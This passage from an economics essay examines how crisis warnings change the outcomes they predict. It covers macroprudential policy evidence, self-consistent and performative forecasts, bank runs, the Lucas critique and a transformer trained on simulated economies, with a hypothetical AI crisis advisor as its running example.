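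*The Transmission of Macroprudential Policy in the Tails*, by Fernández-Gallardo, Lloyd and Manuel (2026), is the best attempt to get around the selection problem. They started with about 480 policy actions in 12 European economies between 1990 and 2017 and removed the roughly 10% that regulators designed to respond to the financial cycle. For example, they left out the Bank of England's March 2016 decision to raise a capital buffer after domestic credit had grown, but kept a requirement for globally important banks that the UK announced in December 2015 for longer-term reasons. In their check of the remaining actions, growth, credit, house prices and interest rates over the previous two years could not jointly predict them.

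They measure effects on economic growth rather than on crises. A one-unit policy tightening on their index had almost no effect on median growth over the next four years, but it raised the tenth percentile, the growth rate that an economy falls below one time in ten, by 0.32 percentage points a year. The highest growth rates fell slightly. Tightening also reduced the fastest credit growth by far more than typical credit growth, as one would expect if it works by restraining booms.

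This is stronger causal evidence than the other two studies provide, but it comes from the wrong kind of policy for judging an advisor. To isolate the effect of policy, Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues had to exclude the actions regulators took in response to rising risk, which are the actions an advisor would recommend. A permanent rule that banks have years to prepare for may work better or worse than a hurried response to a warning.

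Taken together, the studies make it likely that macroprudential action lowers the risk of a crisis, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. The BIS estimate is the closest to the running example, since it covers three years and counts crises. It is a 15-point reduction, half of what the example assumes. If action cut the risk from 40% to 25%, 75 of every 100 heeded warnings would look like false alarms, and 15 of those 75 would be prevented crises. A model refitted to the records would then estimate the risk at 25%, which is too low but still above the 20% threshold, so the regulator would go on acting. The danger of refitting therefore depends heavily on how much action lowers the risk.

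### Withholding warnings at random

A randomized trial would measure it better. The advisor would make a forecast for every country in the red zone, but the regulator would see only a random selection of these forecasts. Any other differences between the countries whose forecasts were shown and those whose forecasts were withheld would then be due to chance, including differences in dangers that no dataset records.

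The number of episodes this requires follows from a standard formula. Suppose the researchers want at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 10%. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9))² / 0.3² ≈ 32

where 0.25 is the average of the two risks and 0.3 is the difference between them. With 32 episodes in each group, about 13 of the withheld warnings and 3 of the delivered ones would end in crisis. If action only lowers the risk to 25%, as the BIS estimate suggests, each group needs about 150 episodes.

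The red-zone rule that counts either sector caught 32 crises, and 36% of its warnings were right, which suggests very roughly 90 separate episodes in 42 countries over 67 years. At that rate, collecting the 64 episodes for the smaller experiment would take nearly half a century. It would probably take longer, because booms come in international waves and the episodes are not independent.

Regulators would also have other sources of information. If half of those who never saw the warning noticed the boom and acted anyway, the risk in the withheld group would be 25% rather than 40%. The experiment would then measure the effect of the warning, which is smaller than the effect of the policy, so it would need about 100 episodes in each group.

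A central bank might defend withholding warnings on the same grounds as medical trials, which withhold treatments when doctors do not know whether they work. The weak results for advanced economies show that regulators are uncertain too. But unlike patients in a trial, depositors and workers would not have consented or even known that they were taking part. Under the running example's assumptions, the 64-episode experiment would cause about ten additional crises. An official who had withheld a correct warning would have to explain that to a legislature.

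The case for randomising is better when the decision is close. If the capital requirement cost 3% of a year's income, acting and not acting would be equally good in expectation, so choosing by lottery would sacrifice nothing. But a regulator can recognise a close decision only if it already has an estimate of the effect. Regulators could instead randomise among individual banks, for example by choosing at random which of several hundred small lenders to inspect early. That could produce an answer within a few years at a bearable cost. Regulators would learn little about fire sales, though, because an inspection that makes one bank safer also protects its neighbours in the comparison group. Random withholding might also help train a forecaster to be honest, but as a way to measure the effect of national policy, it is slow and very hard to justify.

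### The forecaster's reputation

The people who receive the warnings have the same problem as the statisticians, and they also decide whether to keep listening. The law professor Saul Levmore (2026) examines their position in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, an essay on influential forecasters. He begins with the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and saw the city survive because its inhabitants believed him and repented. He also describes a teacher who warns a student that he is likely to fail. The student studies harder and passes, so the warning looks mistaken. Other students then take the teacher's next warning less seriously, and those who needed it may fail.

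Levmore is responding to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who named the problem in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). The paradox is that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. Tabarrok mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated, although an international agreement to phase out the chemicals responsible helped prevent the harm. Tabarrok thinks politicians respond by preparing to cope with disasters rather than to avoid them, because the public can see only the coping.

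The running example shows how little a record of heeded warnings reveals about an advisor's skill. A good advisor's warnings mark a 40% risk that action cuts to 10%, while a worthless advisor's warnings fall on countries at the ordinary 7% risk and lead to action that changes nothing. Ten heeded warnings in a row without a crisis would happen 35% of the time with the good advisor and 48% of the time with the worthless one. A sensible policymaker would learn almost nothing from such a run, and a less careful one would conclude that the advisor raises false alarms. If governments had ignored all ten warnings, a run without a crisis would have a probability of 0.6% with the good advisor, so it would be strong evidence that the advisor was not good. Levmore draws the same conclusion in general terms, that a forecaster's skill can be properly tested only when people ignore the forecast or do not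 know of it, or when the event would have happened regardless.

A forecaster who expects this loss of credit may stay silent or soften the warning, and Levmore accepts that even excellent forecasters may make forecasts that differ from what they believe. But he doubts that this always leads to too little precaution. A politician who fails to prepare for a disaster that then strikes is likely to lose office, which encourages precaution. People also forgive a mistaken warning if they value what it led them to do, as when the student is glad to have learned the material. Banks are unlikely to feel that way about a capital requirement. Ghosh and colleagues observe that banks dislike holding extra capital because it reduces their profits, and that homeowners enjoy rising house prices.

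Levmore also considers forecasters who give a two-part warning, such as "you will probably fail unless you study, and probably pass if you do." This protects the forecaster's reputation, because a pass no longer contradicts the warning. A crisis advisor would have the same protection if it announced a 40% chance of a crisis without action and a 10% chance with it. But whenever the warning was heeded, outcomes would test only the 10% estimate, and a worthless advisor could publish the same two numbers.

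Levmore expects investors in financial markets to solve much of the problem through repeated experience, as they learn how others react to a famous forecaster and allow for those reactions. He does not expect this of politicians, or of ship captains who steer around icebergs, because they face too few comparable events. Crisis warnings are closer to the captain's case, since an average country had about two red-zone episodes in 67 years on the rough count above.

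## Whether a published forecast can still come true

Heeded warnings look wrong afterwards because the reaction to them changes the probability of a crisis from the one the advisor announced. An advisor could try to avoid this by predicting the reaction and announcing the probability that will hold once everyone has heard it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that no economic forecaster could succeed at this.

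Oskar Morgenstern gave three reasons to doubt economic forecasts, according to Leonard (2010) in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*. First, economic samples are small and mix unlike conditions, so the probability methods that work in the natural sciences don't suit them. Second, the processes behind the business cycle are too irregular to follow more than loose laws. Third, people who hear a forecast form new expectations and act on them, which makes the forecast false.

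The record of crisis indicators supports the objection that the samples are too small, but more data could in principle answer it. The objection that people react to a forecast and so change the outcome would apply even to a forecaster who understood the economy perfectly. The forecaster can try to allow for these reactions, but the corrected forecast is also public, so people react to it too and it also fails. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) traces this infinite regress to Morgenstern.

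A published forecast can change the outcome and still come true, if the forecaster took people's reaction into account when choosing the number. The claim that a reaction must make the forecast false is therefore the weak step in the argument.

According to Antholz (2006), *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, a history of how researchers graded German forecasts, Morgenstern's conclusion dominated German economists' thinking about forecasts for decades. In February 1928 a Berlin institute suggested that the business cycle might become calmer over the next few years, and the Great Depression began the following year. This seemed to support Morgenstern, but there is no sign that the forecast failed because people believed it. Antholz found no journal article before 1967 that checked German forecasts numerically. Studies over the next two decades mostly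 put the average error in growth forecasts at between one and a little over two percentage points. Those errors are large for an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, but they could have many causes and do not show that publishing the forecasts made them wrong.

### The 1954 answer

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to a price forecast. Simon studied elections, in which a poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

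Their answer uses a response function R, the rule that gives the probability of the outcome once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. Suppose that regulators in the running example do more when the report is more alarming, so that

R(p) = 0.40 − 0.5p

until the risk reaches 10%, where it stays however alarming the report. An announcement of 40% then produces a risk of 20%, and an announcement of 20% produces a risk of 30%. To find the forecast that comes true, set p = 0.40 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.40 and p = 26.7%. An advisor that announces 26.7% changes the risk and is still right.

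Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that such a number exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. For a single probability, the proof takes a few lines. Let

h(p) = R(p) − p

At p = 0, h equals R(0), which is a probability and so cannot be negative. At p = 1, h equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If R is continuous, so is h, and by the intermediate value theorem h equals zero at some p from 0 to 1, where R(p) = p. In the example, h falls from 0.40 to −0.90 and crosses zero at 26.7%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to an advisor that forecasts the risk in several countries at once.

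A self-consistent forecast can exist even when successive corrections never reach it. In the example, they do approach it. An advisor that begins at 40% sees a risk of 20%, so it announces 20%. Further corrections give 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they converge on 26.7%. Grunberg and Modigliani warn against reading their theorem as an account of how Morgenstern's regress ends, as the philosopher Roger Buck had done. If regulators reacted three times as strongly, with R(p) = 0.40 − 1.5p and the same floor of 10%, an advisor that began at 40% would next announce 10%, then 25%, and would alternate between those two figures forever. Yet a forecast of 16% would come true if the advisor announced it at the start.

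The 26.7% is an overall forecast like those in the previous section, except that the chance of action now depends on the forecast. The risk is the same as if about 44% of governments took full action and the rest did nothing.

### When officials act at a threshold

The theorem requires a continuous response, but many regulators would act only when an estimate crosses a set threshold. Suppose officials raise the capital requirement if the advisor reports a risk of 25% or more, and otherwise do nothing. The risk is then 40% after any report below 25% and 10% after any other report. No report can match the risk that follows it, because R jumps from 40% to 10% without passing through the values in between.

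No forecast can be correct if officials' threshold for acting is above 10% and no higher than 40%. If the threshold were 10% or lower, the advisor could announce 10%, officials would act, and the forecast would be correct. If it were above 40%, the advisor could correctly announce 40%, because officials wouldn't act. The more effective the policy, the wider the range of thresholds at which no forecast is correct.

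The advisor can get around the problem by choosing at random, with equal probability, between reporting 25% and 24.9%. Officials then act half the time, and crises follow in 25% of cases on average, which almost exactly matches the average report. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated when rounded to the nearest whole number. But grouping them by exact value shows that a crisis followed 40% of the 24.9% forecasts and 10% of the 25% forecasts.

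Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, generalises this solution. He proves that a forecaster that may randomise can be calibrated in a demanding sense however abruptly people respond. The condition is

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, p is the report, x is what the forecaster knows about the case, E is the average over cases, and ε is a small tolerance. Each test c assigns weights to the cases to check whether the forecaster is systematically wrong about those with the most weight. If the only test weights every case equally, the average report must match the average outcome. If a second test counts only countries with large banking systems, the two averages must also match for those countries.

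For the hovering advisor, the left-hand side is about 0.075 times the difference between the test's weights for reports of 24.9% and 25%. If the weights change smoothly with p, this difference approaches zero as the two reports move closer together. If the weights are +1 below the threshold and −1 at or above it, the error is 0.15 however close the reports are. Officials make the same sharp distinction when they act on one report and ignore the other, so the forecasts are not calibrated for them, though they remain calibrated for readers who treat the two reports as nearly the same.

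Perdomo also shows how to find such a forecaster without knowing the response function. The method starts with an algorithm designed to stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One such algorithm keeps a running total of past errors, weighted by how closely each past case and forecast resemble the present ones, and looks for a forecast that makes the total zero. After n rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the n earlier prediction rules at random for each new forecast.

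The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many cases, which is easy for an online platform but impossible for a crisis advisor. Even for the simplest test, Perdomo's general bound requires about 25,000 cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most five percentage points. The historical record holds only about 90 red-zone episodes. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees very little with so few cases.

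An advisor that does not know the threshold at which officials act may not need to randomise. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a forecaster can average over anything it is unsure of. Suppose the advisor thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 30%. It then believes a report of 25% has a 50% chance of triggering action. If the risk is 10% when officials act and 40% when they don't, the advisor's expected risk is 25%. The report matches the advisor's beliefs, although the actual risk will be either 10% or 40%, depending on the officials' threshold.

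### Calibrated forecasts with large errors

If the advisor announced 25% for all hundred red-zone countries, every government would act and about 10 crises would follow. When it hovers by randomising its forecasts, only half of the governments act and about 25 crises follow. This improves calibration but results in about 15 more crises, and chance decides which countries are protected.

It has not even gained accuracy in the usual sense. If an announcement of p leads to a probability r, the expected squared error is

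(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right, and it is largest when r is 50%. Announcing 25% every time gives an error of 0.15² + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.11, while hovering gives about 0.19. The steady forecast is badly calibrated, but its error is smaller because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

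Perdomo uses a more extreme case to show how bad a calibrated forecaster can be. The event's probability is one percentage point above the announced probability for announcements up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. No announcement is exactly right, but a forecaster that hovers around 50% passes every smooth test of calibration. Its squared error is almost 0.25, the worst any forecast can produce in this example. A forecaster that announced 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

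The hovering forecaster's record would not show the problem. Perdomo proves that a forecaster calibrated in his sense is also performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would have fitted the resulting events better. Other forecasts look no better because the record contains only the events that followed the forecasts actually made.

In the same example, announcing 100% also gives an error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a financial crisis, announcing 100% makes a crisis nearly certain, while the other forecast almost eliminates the risk.

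### Several forecasts that would all come true

When regulators act on a warning, announcing a higher probability of crisis, p, tends to lower the actual probability, R(p). If R(p) falls as p rises, the two can be equal at most once, so there is at most one self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after it is published. When a warning frightens depositors, a higher announced probability tends to raise the actual one, and there may be several self-consistent forecasts.

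Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so f(p) = p at each of those values. The newspaper could announce any of the three and be exactly right. But announcing 30% leads to a risk of 24.6%, and announcing 70% leads to a risk of 71.8%.

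To see which forecasts are stable, suppose the newspaper makes a small error and then keeps replacing its forecast with the probability it has just produced. Near a self-consistent forecast, each round multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f, which is

f′(p) = 1 − 1.5[(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)]

| Announced risk | Expected runs among 100 such banks | Slope of f | Effect of a small error |
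|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.40 | Shrinks by more than half each round |
| 60% | 60 | 1.225 | Grows by over a fifth each round |
| 90% | 90 | 0.64 | Shrinks by about a third each round |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are therefore stable, and 60% is unstable. A newspaper that began at 30% would move to 24.6%, then 19.5%, then 15.5%, and eventually to about 10%. One that began at 70% would move towards 90%. The newspaper's first guess would determine whether runs became rare or common, even if it had no better reason for 70% than for 30%.

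Stability describes what happens when the newspaper corrects its forecast repeatedly, but it can't correct a forecast for a bank that has already failed. Stability also doesn't make a forecast desirable, since 90% is as self-consistent as 10% and leads to 80 more runs per hundred banks. Either forecast would pass a calibration test, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds, such as the harm that runs do. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could use such a forecaster only where there is one self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. They add that, ideally, a very capable forecaster would not think about how to influence the world at all.

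A government can help by changing the response function. Suppose deposit insurance halves the amount by which any announcement raises the risk above 10%. An announcement of 90% would then produce a risk of 50%, and an announcement of 60% would produce 35%, so neither would come true. Only 10% would remain self-consistent. The slope would now be below 1 everywhere, which rules out a second self-consistent forecast.

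### Evidence that warnings move deposits

The bank-run function is invented, so it doesn't show how strongly real depositors respond. The run on IndyMac, a Californian mortgage bank, is a well-documented case. In late June 2008 the US senator Charles Schumer released a letter to regulators expressing concern about the bank's survival. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next eleven business days, about 7% of its $19 billion in deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed the letter for the run. The agency had an interest in doing so, because the obvious alternative was to blame its own supervision. Its director also accepted that the bank was already in distress.

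No one can tell from a single bank what would have happened without the letter, but an episode from the Great Depression allows a better comparison. In August 1932 the US House of Representatives unexpectedly released partial lists of banks that had borrowed in secret from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's emergency lender. The economist Sriya Anbil found that the banks on the lists lost 5% to 7% of their deposits relative to banks that were not on them. Depositors had reason to read the lists as a sign of weakness, though the lists were not forecasts.

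Both cases support the premise that published information about a bank can move its deposits. They provide much less evidence about how depositors' responses vary with the forecast probability, because they compare an announcement with silence. To find out whether there are several self-consistent forecasts, a researcher would need to know how depositors respond to a 60% warning compared with a 50% one. The researcher would also need to convert lost deposits into a probability of failure, since losing 7% of deposits might cause a bank with few assets it can sell quickly to fail but have little effect on another bank.

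Forecasters have sometimes kept quiet because they feared such reactions. The Harvard Economic Service published monthly reports on the American economy in the 1920s. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant there noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, saw nothing in current business conditions to justify the forecast and feared that a pessimistic report from such an influential service could itself do harm. By his own later account, he suppressed the finding. The published report did not mention a possible downturn, and the stock market crashed that October. Crum's fear may have been reasonable, but he also withheld a warning from anyone who could have used it well.

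### What the forecaster would have to know

Even if a self-consistent forecast exists, the advisor has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The self-consistent forecast changes with the degree of belief. If regulators in the running example believed the advisor only half as much, the response function would be 0.40 − 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast would be 32%. If the advisor overestimated its influence and announced 26.7%, the risk would be 33.3%.

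In a hundred episodes, that is the difference between about 27 crises and 33, which chance could easily produce. The advisor might therefore take decades to notice that it had misjudged its influence. By then its record would probably have changed how much people believed it, which would have changed the correct forecast again.

Small errors of this kind can matter a lot in theory. Palacio-Vera describes how the economist Kurt Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964 to farm prices that rise and fall in cycles. If the public forecast was perfect and the market was stable to begin with, the swings died away and the price settled. If the forecast was imperfect, the price never reached equilibrium, even when people only partly believed the forecast.

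Palacio-Vera's own model gives more encouraging results for some situations. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When a group contains enough hermits, a forecaster who could predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how far people will believe the forecast. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, it can come true even if it would have been wrong had it stayed private, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

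Regulators who act to prevent a crisis they expect behave somewhat like hermits. But a crisis warning reaches regulators and depositors at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two results applies. In the model, people also revise their expectations after each forecasting error. This assumption suits daily traffic much better than financial crises, which are rare.

Using more data may not help either. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of trade under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. His model is not about banking crises, but it is a reason for caution about an AI advisor valued mainly for the breadth of its data.

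The 1954 theorem therefore refutes Morgenstern's claim that publishing a forecast must make it wrong, but it gives a crisis advisor little practical help. It doesn't supply the response function or rule out there being several self-consistent forecasts. It also doesn't show that a self-consistent forecast is a good one to announce. In the running example, announcing 26.7% leads to about 27 crises in a hundred countries, and the forecast is exactly right. Announcing 60% would lower the risk to 10%, which means about 17 fewer crises, but the forecast would be wrong by 50 percentage points.

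A regulator needs an advisor that is both accurate and useful. If the advisor announces the risks with and without action, instead of a single figure, both forecasts stay true whatever the regulator decides. This removes the circularity caused by the regulator's own response, but not that caused by depositors, who may hear "40% without action" and withdraw their money before the regulator has decided.

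## The Lucas critique and whether neural networks escape it

An advisor that reports the risk of a crisis with and without action needs some basis for the second figure, and the obvious one is the record of how banks, borrowers and depositors behaved under past rules. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such records are a poor guide to what will happen under different rules, because people plan around the rules they expect to face. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

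Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that economists then used to compare policies. They had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is policy (an interest rate, for example), ε(t) stands for random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra £100 of income households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. They then tried out policies by changing x and leaving θ alone. Lucas proposed two equations instead:

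x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The new symbol λ describes the rule that policymakers follow, and η(t) stands for their random departures from it. Behaviour, θ, now depends on the rule. Changing the rule therefore changes both the policy that people face at each date and how they behave. An economist who knew θ perfectly under the old rule would still have the wrong values for the new one, and more data from the old period would not help.

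Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods and expected them to improve, but he denied that this success was evidence about untried policies. He also rejected the hope that behaviour changes slowly enough for the old equations to remain accurate for a few quarters. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, households know that their incomes will soon recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

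### Inflation and output

The critique's best-known target is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Policymakers in the 1960s thought they could create more jobs by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high.

In Lucas's account, a firm produces more when the price of its own product rises relative to other prices. The firm sees its own price at once but has to guess how much of any rise is general inflation. If we set the strength of firms' response to one, output differs from its trend by

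w × (inflation − expected inflation), where w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The variance τ² measures how much individual prices move relative to one another, and σ² measures how far the general price level strays from what people expected. Suppose that τ² is 4, σ² is 1 and people expect 2% inflation. Then w is 0.8, and each extra point of inflation goes with 0.8% more output. An economist who had fitted this relationship would predict that a permanent increase in inflation to 5% would raise output by 2.4%, but once people expect 5%, the gain is zero. If the central bank instead tried unpredictable bursts of inflation, and these raised σ² to 4, w would fall to 0.5, because firms would learn that a higher price for their product often means only that all prices are rising.

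### Credit growth and crises

The link between credit growth and crises could weaken in a similar way, for two separate reasons. Suppose the percentage risk of a crisis within three years is

risk = 7 + 3.3c − 10k

where c is the growth in debt beyond its normal pace, as a percentage of GDP, and k is the extra capital that regulators require, in percentage points. The coefficients are invented to match the running example. A boom with c = 10 gives a risk of 40% if regulators do nothing and 10% if they add three points of capital.

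Now suppose regulators adopt a rule that sets k at 0.3c. Substituting this into the equation gives

risk = 7 + (3.3 − 10 × 0.3)c = 7 + 0.3c

Credit booms look almost harmless in data collected under this rule because the capital requirement offsets their risk. Banks and borrowers behave exactly as before, so booms would be as dangerous as ever if regulators dropped the rule. An advisor can allow for this by including the capital requirement in its model and estimating separate coefficients for capital and credit. This works only if regulators sometimes depart from the rule, since otherwise capital and credit always move together.

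Banks may also change their behaviour. If they meet the new requirement but make riskier loans, each point of extra capital might remove only 6 points of risk instead of 10. The risk in the boom would then be 7 + 33 − 18 = 22%, while an advisor that had estimated both original coefficients perfectly would forecast 10%. If banks instead lent less during booms because they expected the requirement to rise, debt might grow by only 5% of GDP beyond normal, and the risk would be 8.5%. Data from a time without the rule cannot show which will happen.

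Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, use the same algebra to argue that Lucas overstated his case. They treat the critique as the problem of separating policy's effect on the economy from policymakers' reaction to the economy, which is hard but possible in principle if economists can find policy changes that had an outside cause. This answers the problem of offsetting well, but it is a weaker answer to changed behaviour because θ(λ) allows the separated coefficients to change too.

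Chatelain and Ralf also mention economists who looked for changes in several key equations between 1960 and about 1980 and found few. One of them, Alan Blinder, complained in 1982 that people could "scream mindlessly, 'Lucas critique!' and the conversation ends". But Chatelain and Ralf point out that a combined coefficient can stay the same while its parts change. If regulators set k at 0.1c and riskier lending raised the 3.3 to 4.3, the combined coefficient on credit growth would still be 3.3. A stable link between credit and crises is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

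### Rules, forecasts and targets

The Lucas critique concerns how a new rule changes people's behaviour, which can happen even if nobody publishes a forecast. Performative prediction concerns the effect of the forecast itself, such as starting a bank run under rules that are decades old. The response function in the previous section gave the risk that follows each announcement, assuming that regulators and banks behave as before. A new rule can change that function. For example, if banks adapted to the rule so that the regulators' reaction removed only half as much risk, the self-consistent forecast would rise from 26.7% to 32%, just as it did when regulators only half believed the advisor.

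If a law tied banks' capital requirements to an AI advisor's forecasts, each forecast would change the requirements, and banks would plan their lending around the expected changes before the advisor announced anything.

A related idea, Goodhart's law, states in its popular form that a measure becomes less reliable once officials use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s about attempts to control the money supply. Suppose banks respond to the capital rule by moving some loans to affiliated lenders that the official statistics leave out. Debt still grows by 10% of GDP beyond normal, but the statistics show 6%, so regulators add 1.8 points of capital instead of 3, and the risk is again 22%.

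Hiding loans has the same result as making riskier ones. Better statistics would bring the risk back down to 10% if banks were hiding loans, but would not lower the risk from riskier lending that the statistics already counted in full.

### When past data can still be a guide

Small changes in policy may not change how people behave. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) call an intervention modest if it does not significantly change people's beliefs about how policymakers generally act. Central banks sometimes depart from their usual practice, and an ordinary departure gives people little reason to change their plans. Leeper and Zha studied postwar US monetary policy and found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. A linear model could reliably forecast their effects, some of which were large enough to matter.

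A small intervention that persists is more likely to change beliefs than a large one that soon ends. In a simplified example, an interest rate normally departs from the central bank's rule by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points a quarter. A single departure of 0.5 points is two standard deviations from zero, which is unusual but not extreme. Eight departures of 0.25 points in the same direction add up to 2 points. The total of eight random departures has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points (0.25 × √8), so a total of 2 is almost three standard deviations from zero and would give people good reason to suspect a new rule.

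McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that past policy surprises can reveal the effects of a new rule, even a very different one, without a detailed model of how people behave. The proof requires effects to be linear, so that doubling a policy doubles its effect whatever the state of the economy. It also requires that people respond only to the path they expect policy to take, not to the reasons for it.

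Suppose a new rule would set the capital requirement 1 point above its current level this year and 2 points above it next year. Regulators have never tried this, but they have surprised banks in two other ways. When they raised the requirement by 1 point immediately, and banks expected half of the rise to remain the next year, lending fell by 1% as a result. When they announced that the requirement would be 1 point higher the following year, the announcement reduced lending by 2%. Adding 1.5 times the announced rise to the immediate rise reproduces the new rule, with an increase of 1 point this year and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points next year. The new rule should therefore reduce lending by 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%.

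An older method, which McKay and Wolf trace to Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, imitates a new policy rule by adding a new surprise in every period. People in that calculation never expect the next surprise, although they would expect it under a real rule. McKay and Wolf instead put all the surprises at the start, so people know the whole policy path from then on.

Matching any possible path over twenty quarters would take twenty different kinds of surprise, but researchers have found only a few. McKay and Wolf used two series of US interest-rate surprises, one fairly short-lived and the other more gradual. These let them closely approximate several alternative rules for responding to one type of economic shock, but not a rule that held the interest rate fixed.

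### Whether crisis policy meets these conditions

A rise in capital requirements large enough to stop a boom is unlikely to be modest. In the running example, it lasts three years and goes in one direction. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, similarly concludes that calculations that treat policy as a series of surprises are most credible for short, moderate interventions. They are least credible for large, persistent, one-sided ones, which may lead people to believe that the regime has changed.

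Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), for example, asked in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* what path of interest rates the Federal Reserve should have chosen at the start of 2006, before the 2008 crisis, to stabilise output and inflation over the next eight quarters. When they assumed that each change would surprise the public, their method recommended a substantially tighter policy than the actual one. But that policy required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they acknowledge makes the assumption less credible. A policymaker trying to prevent a financial crisis instead would face the same difficulty.

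Regulators could take smaller steps. In the equation above, adding 0.3 points of capital would lower the risk from 40% to 37% and probably wouldn't change anyone's beliefs. An advisor could forecast the effect of such a step fairly well, but the boom would remain almost as dangerous.

McKay and Wolf's requirement that effects be linear also does not fit crises well. Extra capital saves a bank only from losses that its existing capital could not absorb, so the benefit depends heavily on the size of the shock. The red-zone record also suggests that effects are not linear, because fast growth in credit and asset prices together was much more dangerous than fast growth in either alone.

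Banks and depositors may also care why policy has changed. McKay and Wolf name an important exception to their result, when policymakers know something the public does not. A policy action then reveals information as well as changing policy. Bank regulators are in this position because they see confidential balance sheets, and an AI advisor would probably increase their advantage. A sudden rise in capital requirements can therefore alarm depositors. The method looks better suited to rules that regulators announce years ahead and apply mechanically.

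Lucas thought that people's responses would be easier to predict under a rule they understood. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". If a regulator followed an AI advisor whose reasoning nobody could summarise, banks could not work out the regulator's rule, and the rule might change whenever developers updated the model. Such an advisor might still help under existing rules, for example by identifying which banks to inspect, but it would have little basis for forecasting the effects of new rules.

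### A transformer in a simulated economy

A neural network might avoid the problem if its training data covered many policy rules. It could then learn how behaviour varies with the rule, which is the function θ(λ) that Lucas said economists needed to estimate. History contains too few rules for this, so researchers have turned to simulated economies, where they can change the rule as often as they like.

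The economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas describe one such experiment in *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?* They generated data from the New Keynesian model, a standard structural model in which households plan ahead, firms cannot adjust all their prices at once, and a central bank sets interest rates by a rule. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on this data, then tested it on economies whose parameters were not in the training data.

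In one test, Gupta and Imas gave the transformer the parameters of a new economy and the shocks that hit it, and had it forecast output, inflation and the interest rate over 50 periods. The forecasts were very close to the simulated values, though they slightly understated the extremes. A linear model fitted to past values, the kind Lucas criticised, had a mean squared error about ten times as large.

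A harder test was to trace the effects of a single shock, such as an unexpected change in policy. The transformer usually got the direction of the immediate effect right, and its estimates of the longer-run effect were roughly the right size. In between, its forecasts swung up and down too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. Gupta and Imas concluded that neural networks make the critique less of a problem in practice, at least for rules similar to those in the training data, but do not eliminate it.

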